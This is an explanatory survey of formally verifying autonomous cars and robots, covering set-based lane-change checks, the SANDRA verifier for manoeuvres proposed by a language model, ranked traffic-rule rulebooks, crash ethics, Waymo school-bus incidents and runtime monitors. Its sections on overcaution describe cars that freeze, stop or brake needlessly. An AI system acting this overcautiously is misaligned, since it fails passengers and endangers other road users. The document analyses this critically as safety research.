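Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s wants to move into the left lane, where another car is 15 metres ahead and travelling at 15 m/s. The first car can brake or accelerate at up to 6 m/s², and the other car can brake at up to 8 m/s². For simplicity, the example leaves out reaction times and the time needed to move sideways. All distances in the table are measured from the first car's starting point.

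| Time | Where the front of the first car could be | Back of the other car if it keeps its speed | Back of the other car if it brakes fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 17 to 23 m | 30 m | 26 m |
| 2 s | 28 to 52 m | 45 m | 29.1 m |
| 3 s | 33 to 87 m | 60 m | 29.1 m |

If the other car keeps its speed, the first car always has a safe position available. After three seconds, for example, it could safely be anywhere from 33 to 60 metres along. But if the other car brakes fully, it stops with its back at 29.1 metres, and the first car cannot stop before 33.3 metres. The lane change is therefore safe only if nothing unexpected happens. With a starting gap of 25 metres, the back of the other car would stop at 39.1 metres, and the first car could stop behind it. The lane change passes this check with any starting gap over 19.3 metres.

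A *most likely prediction* gives a single likely path for each road user, while a *set-based prediction* covers all the positions each one could reach. A guarantee requires a set-based prediction, which still depends on some assumptions about how people behave. Without them, the check would have to allow for a driver in the left lane who accelerates and never gives way, and it would reject almost every lane change in traffic.

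As in RSS, the assumed braking rate also determines how responsibility is divided between drivers. If the check assumes that a driver behind will brake at 8 m/s², the car may force its way into a small gap and leave the other driver to prevent a crash.

Before the car starts a manoeuvre, it also computes a *fail-safe plan*, which it carries out if it cannot verify the next manoeuvre. The plan ends in a state the car can safely maintain for as long as necessary, such as standing still or following the car ahead under a verified cruise control. An induction like the one for RSS then shows that the car stays safe as long as the other road users behave as assumed.

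### A language model that proposes manoeuvres

Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, applied this kind of check to manoeuvres suggested by a large language model. Such a model can interpret a wide range of traffic situations, but it may suggest something physically impossible or illegal. SANDRA describes the traffic to the model in words and has it rank three manoeuvres. Each combines a change of speed (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a choice of lane (stay, left or right). The program turns each manoeuvre into a temporal-logic formula. For "decelerate and move right", this is, in simplified form,

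G(*decelerating*) ∧ F G(*in right lane*).

It then checks the manoeuvres in order and chooses the first one that passes. Engineers can add traffic rules to the formula, so that the car rejects manoeuvres that are safe but illegal.

In one example, a car approaches traffic lights in a German city at 7.7 m/s, and its passenger has asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o, the language model, first suggests accelerating into the right lane. SANDRA rejects this because a car ahead in that lane makes the reachable set empty after 2.4 seconds. It also rejects the second suggestion, moving right at the current speed. The third, slowing down in the current lane, passes even under set-based prediction, but fails once the researchers add the traffic rules. The car is going too fast to restore a legal distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids, so it carries out its fail-safe plan and stops.

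Across 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one of GPT-4o's three suggestions was safe in an average of 99.8 per cent of cases. This test used the other vehicles' recorded movements and left out the traffic rules. The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to respond and a small Qwen3 model took 0.67. Checking all 12 manoeuvres without a language model was faster than waiting for either model. The language model is therefore not needed for safety; its role is to choose a sensible manoeuvre from the safe ones.

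Lin and colleagues also had SANDRA drive in a motorway simulator and compared it with DiLu, an earlier driving system based on a language model. The table gives the results for dense traffic on four lanes, with 30 runs per system and 30 time steps (about six seconds) per run. A collision ended the run, which lowers the counts of rule-compliant steps.

| System | Runs without a collision | Steps at a safe distance | Steps without unjustified hard braking | Distance in completed runs | Steps in fail-safe mode |
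|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 12.1 | 14.7 | 94.8 m | n/a |
| SANDRA, most likely prediction | 73.3% | 17.5 | 19.5 | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 96.7% | 27.2 | 26.3 | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| SANDRA, set-based prediction | 100% | 21.4 | 14.3 | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 27.7 | 23.9 | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

SANDRA had no collisions in this setting or in two others when it used set-based prediction. Thirty runs are too few to demonstrate safety by themselves. The case for safety rests mainly on the proof, and the simulator's well-behaved traffic did not seriously test the proof's assumptions. The researchers have not yet tried SANDRA on a real car.

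Computing the exact reachable set is generally infeasible, so SANDRA computes a slightly larger one. If this larger set is empty, the manoeuvre is impossible. If it is not empty, a safe path may still not exist, so the car cannot rely on the manoeuvre until its path planner finds one, and it needs the fail-safe plan in case none is found.

Of the three traffic rules in these tests, the safe-distance rule prevents collisions and the speed-limit rule is a legal constraint. The rule against braking hard without a reason comes closest to an ethical one, because it protects the drivers behind. SANDRA counts hard braking as justified whenever the car is following its fail-safe plan, so a car can resort to that plan too often without breaking the rule.

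Checking a car's decisions while it drives suits traffic that nobody could model in advance. Engineers still need simulation and testing to find out beforehand how often the car will have to abandon its plan and brake.

### How the cases multiply

Every road user added to a model multiplies the number of situations to check. In the Bosch and Cariad model, another car has 15 possible accelerations each second. Two cars have 15² = 225 combinations and four have 15⁴ = 50,625, before counting lane changes. nuXmv uses formulas to represent many states at once instead of checking them one by one, but its run times still grew quickly.

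| Other cars | Search limited to a fixed number of steps | Search without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to about 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| 2 | up to about 1 minute | 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | up to about 2 minutes | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | up to about 2 minutes | 5.7 days |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes | not reported |

A limited search can find a crash but cannot prove that none will ever happen. The times in the right-hand column do not show how long such a proof would take, because König and colleagues expected all these runs to end in a counterexample. The averages also leave out runs that the researchers stopped, some after days or weeks, and the figure for four cars comes from a single run.

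A few cars may be enough to find faults. Neither crash required more than two other cars, and adding more revealed nothing new. By the highest estimates, four or five cars would cover every relevant situation on a straight motorway. Junctions with cyclists and pedestrians would probably need more, because people there can come from many directions.

The Uppaal model of the junction handled three road users with no noticeable delay, but only because each is either crossing or not crossing. Tulcan and colleagues divide a motorway into cells, so three vehicles on a grid of 15 cells have up to 15³ = 3,375 arrangements at each step. They reduce the search by letting the designer specify how vehicles are positioned relative to each other. For example, if one vehicle always stays directly behind another, the checker can work out its position, which leaves 225 arrangements. They report an exponential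 improvement over their basic algorithm and recommend the method for work done in advance, such as generating test cases.

Reachability analysis largely avoids the multiplication of cases, because the driverless car can compute the set of positions each road user could reach and remove all these sets from its own. A tenth car adds only one more set. But the driverless car has to allow for the worst behaviour from all ten at once, so it becomes more cautious as traffic gets denser.

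### The car that never moves

A car that waited at the line forever would satisfy every junction property that forbids it to enter under certain conditions, such as "never enter while someone is crossing". The planner's property has the same weakness, because a car that stopped in the fast lane of a motorway would never hit anyone in front, and a crash from behind would not count as blamable.

Alves and colleagues did include one property about progress, which is that the car eventually enters once the junction model has told it that it may. That excludes an agent that ignores a clear road, but not one with an excessive idea of a safe gap. If the car insisted on an empty road for a full minute, it might never get permission on a busy street, and all 18 Uppaal properties would still hold. A stronger property would define the gap and set a deadline:

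G((*at junction* ∧ *nobody crossing* ∧ *gap of at least g seconds*) → F≤*d* *enters*).

Someone has to choose the values of *g* and *d*. A small *g* makes other drivers brake, while a large one keeps the passengers waiting and may tempt drivers behind to overtake. The formula should also lift the requirement to enter if someone steps out before the car moves.

In tests, SANDRA's overcaution made the car cover less distance and brake often. Adding the traffic rules to set-based prediction cut the average distance travelled in dense four-lane traffic from 88.6 to 70.1 metres, and the car spent about a quarter of its time in fail-safe mode. Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the starting positions, since most runs began with the car already too close to the one in front. Each run lasted six seconds, so widening that gap took up much of it. The loss might be smaller on a longer drive,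 unless other cars kept moving into the gap.

Without the traffic rules, set-based prediction reduced the distance travelled only slightly in the lightest traffic, where SANDRA covered 113.6 metres and DiLu 116.5. On five lanes of dense traffic, SANDRA covered 86.4 metres and DiLu 102.4. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the runs in which DiLu crashed. SANDRA also braked hard without justification more often when it used set-based prediction, which could endanger drivers behind it.

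Overcaution would be worse in a city street. A pedestrian standing one metre from a car's lane who steps out at 2 m/s could be in the lane in half a second. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² loses 3 m/s in that time, so to be sure of having stopped, it would have to pass everyone standing there at no more than 3 m/s, or about 11 km/h. To drive faster, the car has to rely on most people staying at the kerb. Its designers could assume this of adults who are looking at the traffic but not of small children, provided the car can tell them apart.

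## Traffic rules that conflict and collisions that cannot be avoided

People debating driverless cars often confuse two problems. Sometimes a car should break a minor rule to protect someone, for example by crossing a solid line to avoid a fallen cyclist. Few people would object to this, and the hard part is getting the car to do it only when it should. Much more rarely, every option harms someone, and people disagree about who should bear the harm.

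Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, hold that classical moral dilemmas are rare in everyday traffic but trade-offs between values are common. In one of their examples, a lorry on the motorway slows down while another overtakes it. No rule requires the lorry to slow down, and doing so delays its delivery but helps traffic flow.

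### Ranking the rules

A pass-or-fail formula cannot help a car choose when every available manoeuvre breaks some rule. The rulebook of Censi and colleagues compares the violations instead. Each rule *r* is a function that measures how badly a course of events *x* violates it, with *r*(*x*) = 0 for full compliance. For a speed limit, *r* might be the time the car spends above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. The rulebook also ranks the rules by priority. A course of events *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule *r* that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-priority rule *r*′ with

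*r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*).

The aircraft agent's ethical policy also ranks concerns, but it counts violations without measuring their size. Designers can also leave some pairs of rules in a rulebook unranked. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) explains that this makes rulebooks more general than two common methods: weighted sums, which give all the rules equal rank, and strict lists, which rank every pair.

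### A cyclist, a solid line and an oncoming car

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s when a cyclist falls 9 metres ahead. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 12 metres to stop, so it would hit the cyclist at √(12² − 2 × 6 × 9) = 6 m/s. It could also steer past him, either within its lane or by crossing a solid line. The table shows how much each manoeuvre would violate three rules, with the most important rule on the left.

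| Manoeuvre | Do not collide (impact speed) | Pass cyclists at 1.5 m or more (shortfall) | Do not cross a solid line (time over it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 6 m/s | 1.5 m | 0 |
| Steer past within the lane | 0 | 1 m | 0 |
| Cross the line, opposite lane empty | 0 | 0 | 2 s |
| Cross the line, oncoming car close | 20 m/s | 0 | 2 s |

If the opposite lane is empty, the driverless car crosses the line. Braking is the only manoeuvre that causes a collision, and crossing leaves the cyclist more room than steering past him within the lane. If an oncoming car is close, crossing is the worst choice, so the driverless car stays in its lane and passes half a metre from the cyclist.

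The result depends on the ranking. If the designers ranked the solid-line rule above the cyclist's clearance, the car would pass him at half a metre even on an otherwise empty road. If they left those two rules unranked, the planner could choose either way of steering past him, because neither would count as better. Censi and colleagues value this freedom for details that don't matter to designers, but here it would leave an important choice to chance.

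Now suppose the cyclist is just riding slowly, as in the case that divided the experts Suryana and colleagues interviewed. Waiting behind him breaks none of the three rules and only delays the car. If a rule about making progress outranks the rule about the line, the car will cross the line on an empty road. Otherwise it will wait. A rulebook cannot settle the experts' disagreement, but it shows which two rules they need to rank.

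The table also treats each outcome as certain, but a real car can only estimate the chance of a collision. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the method to uncertain outcomes. Designers then have to decide how small the risk of a collision must be before the car should accept it to avoid a definite violation of a less important rule.

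*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* points out that one ranking of rules will not suit every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may put progress above the rules of the road and drive against the traffic. It also presents an algorithm that starts from a default ranking and swaps the priorities of groups of rules until the ranking best matches people's judgements of sample drives.

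The size of a full rulebook is another difficulty. In 2019, Censi and colleagues' cars used rulebooks of about 15 rules for a limited area of operation. The team estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

### Finding the least serious violation

A planner can search the huge number of possible paths for the best one by minimising violations of the top rule, then of the next rule without making the first result worse, and so on. This takes a separate search for each rule. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do it in a single search.

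They first measure each violation by its size and duration, so a car that strays from its lane and returns quickly scores better than one that stays out. They then round the result to one of a few levels, because otherwise a negligible difference on the top rule would outweigh a huge difference on every rule below it.

Finally, they combine the levels into a single number. In their example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision has priority over making progress, which has priority over staying in the lane. If *c*, *p* and *l* are the levels of violation for these rules, the planner minimises

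*s* = 32*c* + 4*p* + *l*.

| Path | *c* | *p* | *l* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the vehicle and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

Since *l* is at most 3 and *p* at most 6, the lower rules combined can never outweigh a higher one. Halder and colleagues prove that ranking paths by *s* always gives the same order as comparing their levels rule by rule.

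Rounding can change which path wins, so whoever sets the levels decides which differences are too small to matter. Before rounding, the path that gets furthest narrowly beats the one above it in the table on progress. After rounding, the two tie on progress, and the one that strays less from the lane wins.

The researchers tested the planner with 12 ranked rules in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. It took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the rule-by-rule method. The rule-by-rule method found no solution in 51.3 per cent of the scenarios. Where both methods succeeded, their solutions were almost equally good. In one scenario, the car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane, and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in front of it.

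That simulated car updated its plan every 0.2 seconds, so the planner would have to run about twice as fast to keep up on the road. Halder and colleagues have not yet tested the planner on a real vehicle.

Their 12-rule ranking also differs from the one in their example. It puts staying in the lane sixth and keeping to the schedule last, so a car would wait indefinitely behind a broken-down vehicle if waiting was safe and broke only the schedule rule. The proof about *s* holds for both rankings.

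Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, gave up strict priority for faster computation. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. Their controller squares each violation and multiplies it by a weight, which is much larger for safety than for comfort. A large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a small loss of safety. With weights of 1,000 and 1, a safety violation of 0.1 gets a penalty of 10 and a comfort violation of 4 gets a penalty of 16, so the controller would accept the safety violation to avoid the discomfort.

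The controller usually planned in 28 milliseconds. In simulations based on 150 recorded traffic scenes, it complied with safety and traffic rules almost exactly as well on average as the recorded human drivers. However, its compliance with speed limits was 2.3 percentage points lower, and it left the drivable surface more often. It records how far it relaxes each rule, which would help an investigator. Hajieghrary and colleagues describe it as a prototype and do not claim that it is formally safe.

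### Proving that a violation was necessary

For a planner that may break rules, one would like to prove a property such as

G(*crosses solid line* → ¬*safe option within lane*).

Part of Halder and colleagues' proof concerns how the planner compares paths. With the three rules in their example, a path has 2 × 7 × 4 = 56 possible sets of levels, so a checker could easily test all 56² = 3,136 pairs. Their full set of rules allows 2⁵² sets for a single path, which is far too many to list, but a general mathematical proof like theirs covers them all.

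The search for paths is harder to verify. The planner tries a limited number of random paths, so it may overlook a safe one within the lane and cross the line unnecessarily. On 10,000 small problems with known solutions, its score was on average only 0.26 per cent worse than the best possible, but it could still have made a few serious mistakes.

Halder and colleagues therefore use the planner only after an ordinary planner fails to find a path that obeys every rule. They also want a safety operator or an automated verification system to approve any manoeuvre that deliberately breaks a rule. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

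The reachable sets that SANDRA computes could provide part of this automated check. An empty set for staying in the lane is evidence that the car needs to leave the lane, but the car still has to check that the opposite lane is safe.

### Agents that reason about conflicts

Some researchers propose adding a program that weighs conflicting values while the car drives. *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions* (Alves, Dennis and Fisher, 2021) describes an ethical agent that monitors the road and recommends actions to the agent driving the car. It gives a score of 10 to keeping other road users safe, 10 to keeping passengers safe and 9 to obeying traffic rules. Minor damage to the car scores −1 and minor damage to other objects −2.

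In one example, the light is green but a pedestrian is hurrying across. Braking scores 10 because it keeps the pedestrian safe, and driving on scores 9 because it follows the traffic rules, so the ethical agent recommends braking. In the other, a car is also close behind. Both options now score 10, and the ethical agent prompts the human driver to take over.

The driver would have very little time to respond, and the paper specifies no default action in the meantime. The tie arises only because the agent scores safety as all or nothing. Hitting a pedestrian is usually much worse than being hit from behind in a car, so a finer scale would probably favour braking. Even a correct recommendation might have no effect, because the driving agent can reject it. Alves and colleagues left the implementation and model checking to future work.

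In *Brake or Drive*, Rakow and Schwammberger (2023) propose "moral" traffic agents that use values to decide between conflicting traffic rules. The UK Highway Code tells drivers to keep off the pavement, for example, but drivers often mount it to let an emergency vehicle pass. The agent would follow several moral theories in order of priority. Legislators would supply the most important one, and an owner's preferences, such as saving fuel, would rank lower.

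The agent would sort its options into rough classes from morally good to morally bad and estimate its confidence in each judgement. When it was not confident enough, it would hand the decision to a person. Rakow and Schwammberger acknowledge that some emergencies leave no time to hand over the decision, and they expect many conflicts to fall into a grey area that the agent cannot resolve. They planned to use model checking to find conflicts between traffic rules but had not yet done so.

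Rakow and colleagues (2025) would do more of the work at the design stage. Developers would specify the situations in which a car may decide for itself, how it must rank values in those situations, and when it must hand over control. They would find out what people value by searching a model of traffic for encounters in which the car obeys the law but someone may still object. For example, a cyclist might feel intimidated by a car that passes at a legal distance, and discussing variations of the scene could reveal that noise or splashing water matters too. This design is also conceptual, and in June 2026 *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* still described moral traffic agents as a research aim.

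### When every option harms someone

Goodall (2014) argues in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that automated cars will almost certainly crash sometimes, even if all their sensors and programs work perfectly. A train can avoid a collision only by changing its speed, but a car can also steer, so it may be able to choose what it hits.

Designers can decide what a car hits in an unavoidable collision without noticing that they have done so. Halder and colleagues' tests record only whether a collision happens, although their method allows finer scales. If every path leads to a collision, all the paths score the same on the collision rule, and lower-priority rules, such as staying in the lane, determine what the car hits. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies instead, so that a car that cannot stop still slows down as much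 as possible.

One of their planning experiments shows that ranking collisions by fault can lead to a harder crash. A car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car could not stop in time. When the planner treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. It stayed in its lane when the planner gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, and it hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed than in the first case.

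In 2017, the German Ethics Commission said that a car must not choose between potential victims by their personal features. Its guidelines, which Alves and colleagues partly quote, give human life priority over other interests. The commission also said that nobody can program genuine dilemmas in an ethically unquestionable way. The ban limits only the reasons for a choice, so a car with people on every side could still minimise its impact speed or always brake in its lane. However, neutral criteria can favour some groups indirectly. For example, a car that minimises expected injury might steer towards a cyclist because she is wearing a helmet. A regulator would have to decide whether to ban criteria with such indirect effects as well.

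Geisslinger and colleagues propose an explicit formula for distributing risk. Ordinary driving already does this, as bidt's *ethical decisions of autonomous vehicles* explains, because moving closer to a cyclist raises both the chance of a collision and the harm it would do. As a simple illustration (not their formula), let *R*ᵢ be the probability that person *i* is hurt multiplied by the severity of the injury, and let the car minimise

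Σ*R*ᵢ + *w* max *R*ᵢ.

The weight *w* determines how much the person at greatest risk counts. Suppose one position in the lane gives a cyclist a risk of 4 and an oncoming driver a risk of 1, while another gives each of them a risk of 3. The totals are 5 + 4*w* and 6 + 3*w*, so the car chooses the second position, which spreads the risk more equally, only if *w* is greater than 1.

Critics can object that the estimates of harm are uncertain and that no measurement can determine the right value of *w*. Supporters can answer that a car without such a formula still distributes risk, but less visibly, and that designers can add a limit on the risk to any one person. The formula may still conflict with the German ban if its injury estimates take age into account.

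Another approach is to follow public preferences. In surveys for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), participants considered it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save more pedestrians, even when they imagined being in the car with their own child. The dilemma in the title is that people may approve of such cars but not want to buy one. The Moral Machine, a later online experiment, collected choices from people around the world, who tended to favour sparing the young over the old.

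A majority can favour unfair discrimination, so a survey cannot show that a policy is right. Supporters of using surveys can reply that a policy the public rejects is unlikely to last, and that lawmakers can consult preferences within limits set by people's rights. Survey answers also depend on what is asked. Krügel, of the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, reports a study that asked about risks instead of deaths that were sure to happen. Participants were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users, which suggests that the social dilemma may be less severe in realistic conditions.

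Charisi and colleagues warn against confusing the trolley problem with the wider task of managing the effects of driverless cars, and say that deciding whose death to avoid is not necessarily the most important problem. The main challenge to this view is Goodall's argument that a car that can crash will follow some policy when it does. A defender of the view can accept this, choose a simple policy such as braking as hard as possible in the lane, and concentrate on preventing crashes. This is a reasonable way to set research priorities, but the simple policy needs as much scrutiny as any other, because a car that follows it will sometimes hit a person it could have steered around.

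### What a proof adds once someone has chosen a policy

Formalising a policy can expose ambiguities in it. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) examines a possible Mercedes-Benz policy of protecting the people inside the car. In one scenario, two cars can drive straight and kill pedestrians, swerve into each other and kill their own passengers, or hit one of two buses. If both are Mercedes cars, the policy could restrict each car's action separately or their joint decision. Under the joint reading, both cars must drive straight or both must pull left. The company did not specify in its statement which reading it meant, though the paper interprets the policy as applying to individual cars.

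Once the wording is clear, a checker can test whether the planner follows it. The paper cites a German rule that a car must choose damage to property over a person's death. As a property, this becomes

G(*chooses fatal option* → ¬*property-only option available*).

The ban on using personal features requires a different kind of check. For any two situations *s* and *s*′ that differ only in those features, the car must make the same choice:

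*choice*(*s*) = *choice*(*s*′).

Checking this means comparing two runs of the planner, but an ordinary temporal formula describes only one, so the checker has to explore two copies of the planner side by side. The check is easy if the planner never receives information about age or sex, but much harder if a learned component gives it other information correlated with them, such as a pedestrian's height or walking speed.

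None of these checks can show which policy is right, because each takes the policy as given. In Censi and colleagues' crash experiment, the planner swerved under one rulebook and stayed in its lane under the other, following the rules both times. A proof could confirm that it followed either rulebook, but could not show whether avoiding fault justifies a harder crash. Censi and colleagues think national regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability, and that these regulations should follow an informed public debate.

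## What a proof about decisions leaves unproved

Most of the proofs described so far concern what a machine does given its beliefs. A machine can satisfy every property proved this way and still harm someone, because its beliefs may be false or the running machine may differ from the model the engineers checked.

### A misheard refusal and a passed school bus

Suppose a checker has proved that a care robot never calls for help if it believes the user has refused:

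G(B *refused* → ¬*calling*).

In an invented example, a resident slips in her kitchen while the radio is on and says, "Don't call anyone." The speech recogniser misses the first word and outputs "call anyone". The program adds the belief that she agreed, and the robot calls an ambulance. The verified property still holds, because the robot never believed that she had refused. A nurse might have caught the mistake from her tone of voice. *Towards Robots for Social Engagement*, by Cucco, Fisher and colleagues, warns that assistive robots will not be able to respond to a patient's anger or frustration, for example when she refuses medication.

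In October 2025 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, began investigating Waymo's driverless taxis after one stopped for a school bus and then drove around it. The taxi crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, then continued down the other side past the extended stop arm.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the affected Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for school buses and then set off again too early. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the explanation Waymo gave the regulator, which attributed the error to the cars' design rather than to a failure to recognise the bus. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses, and the software could treat a waiting car as being in the bus's way.

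On this account, two rules conflicted. In simplified form, they are

G(*bus signals active* → ¬*passes bus*)

G(*impeding priority vehicle* → F≤*d* *moves on*).

If moving on means passing the bus, a car that believes it is in the way cannot obey both rules when the signals stay on longer than *d* seconds. A checker given both rules could find this conflict without any sensor data, so verifying decisions can catch this fault.

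A later incident is closer to the misheard refusal. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s preliminary findings. The car sent a message asking a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), other vehicles had already passed the bus when the car sent the message. Six vehicles passed it in all, and there was no crash.

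Suppose engineers had proved that the car never passes a school bus when it believes the bus's signals are active. If the program believed the assistant's answer, the car satisfied that property while breaking Texas law. The information in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is preliminary and subject to change.

Another investigation concerns a child whom a Waymo car struck outside a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. She had run into the road from between queuing vehicles, and her injuries were minor. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened the case, and neither agency has announced a finding that the car failed to detect her. Waymo says the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, as Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents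 As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*.

NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools, including their speed. On Waymo's figures, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car going √(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph. This calculation ignores the child's movement, but it suggests that a slightly lower speed limit for the car near schools could matter as much as better detection.

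### False beliefs and missing situations

A gap between a machine's sensor readings and its beliefs is hard to detect from its own log, which contains the same false beliefs. The gap shows most clearly when the log disagrees with an independent record. In Austin, as Blad reports, cameras on the school buses recorded the violations. A care home could compare a robot's log of refusals with what residents and carers remember. If a resident refuses something once a day and the recogniser misses even 2 per cent of refusals, the robot will override her about once every 50 days.

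A proof about decisions also leaves unproved that the environment model matches the world. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in a press article, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, that Waymo cars froze and blocked traffic during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights had gone out. A junction model in which every traffic light is red, amber or green has no state for an unlit one. In a 2026 recall notice, NHTSA describes another unexpected situation, in which Waymo's software may let a car enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted motorway driving while it developed a remedy.

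A sign of this gap is that the machine freezes or falls back on its emergency behaviour more often than its designers expected. But the car in the construction zone would keep driving and show no such sign, so engineers also need to check the proof's assumptions directly. They can do this with a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks the system as it operates. For example, if a proof assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s², a monitor can report every time a car in front does.

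*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes monitors for a robot arm that captures space debris. The system had 20 requirements, such as avoiding collisions and touching the object in the right place. The monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced. Tests on physical hardware also showed limitations that had not appeared in simulation, where the system had seemed to meet its requirements.

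A monitor also depends on sensors, so it may miss an error if it uses the same ones as the machine. Stopping the machine when an assumption fails can cause trouble too, as it did in San Francisco, where the stopped cars were an obstruction.

### Code, timing and updates

Even with true beliefs and a good environment model, the running program may behave in ways that its formal model leaves out. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) studied BERT 2, a humanoid robot that hands table legs to a person. In one of 500 simulated handovers, its control program crashed because it could not connect to the motion-planning software within the time allowed. The formal model did not yet include crashes, so checking it could not have revealed this one.

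Engineers can look for such a gap by replaying logs from the real machine through the model and checking for the first step that the model does not allow.

The crash was also a timing fault, because the program would have continued if the connection had been quicker. Webster and colleagues note that it might never happen on the real robot, whose computer may be less busy, but they could not rule it out. Slow decisions are a more general problem because a proof that does not model time treats them as instantaneous. In a simulation in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm's planner took 12.5 seconds to choose each action. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 17.5 metres in that time. Engineers can detect timing problems by recording how old each belief is when the machine acts on it, and by looking for faults that appear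 only when the computer is busy.

Finally, a proof applies to one version of the software. Waymo's recall covered releases from 20 August 2025 until just before the release of 5 November, and the company says it had updated all the affected cars by 17 November. But NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after the update, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports. NHTSA has not yet established whether the remedy was inadequate or what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

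The simplest sign that an update has left a proof out of date is a mismatch between the version number in the proof and the one on the machine. Another is an old fault that reappears after a release. Changing the rules can also put a machine in violation without any action on its part. Waldner and colleagues had their simulated arm push a cube around a grid, and added a new rule partway through each of 400 runs. In 152 runs, the cube was in the restricted central cell when the rule took effect, and in 112 of these it had been allowed there until then. A backup rule required the arm to move the cube out, and the arm did so by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. Designers therefore have to specify what a machine should do if it is already violating a new rule when that rule takes effect.

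### Checking one handover in three ways

Webster and colleagues developed *corroborative verification and validation* to find such gaps. They check the same requirement with a formal model, a simulation and a physical experiment. If the results disagree, they look for the cause, correct whatever is wrong and check again.

In their test, BERT 2 picks up a table leg and holds it out. The person says they are ready, looks at the leg and pulls gently. The robot should let go only if its sensors confirm the person's gaze, the position of their hand and the pressure on the leg. The researchers required 95 per cent of handovers to succeed in a factory and 60 per cent in a research laboratory.

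| Check, in order | Successful handovers | What the researchers learned or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model with guessed sensor accuracy | over 99.99% | The model left out dropped legs |
| 100 simulated handovers | 80% | The robot often dropped the leg, partly because of unrealistic physical settings |
| 100 handovers to ten people | 88% | The robot dropped 2 legs, missed the pressure 7 times and misjudged the hand's location 3 times |
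| 500 simulated handovers after corrections | 87.8% | The control program crashed once |
| Formal model with measured sensor errors | over 99.99% | The model let the sensors keep trying until they succeeded |
| The same, with one reading per sensor | 90.0% | The model still left out dropped legs |
| The same, with dropped legs | 88.2% | The model still left out the crash |
| The same, with the crash | 88.0% | All three methods now roughly agreed |

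Before the people took part, the researchers had the real robot grasp and carry a leg 100 times, and it dropped it only three times. They therefore gave the simulator more realistic weights, materials and joint limits. They also made the simulated motion tracker occasionally lose track of the leg, and reduced the smallest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1.

The formal model needed a less obvious correction. The researchers had measured how often a sensor failed during a whole handover, but the model applied that rate to each reading and allowed many readings. Almost every simulated person therefore succeeded eventually. After the corrections, the success rate is the product of the chances of avoiding each fault:

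0.998 × 0.98 × (91/98) × (95/98) ≈ 0.880.

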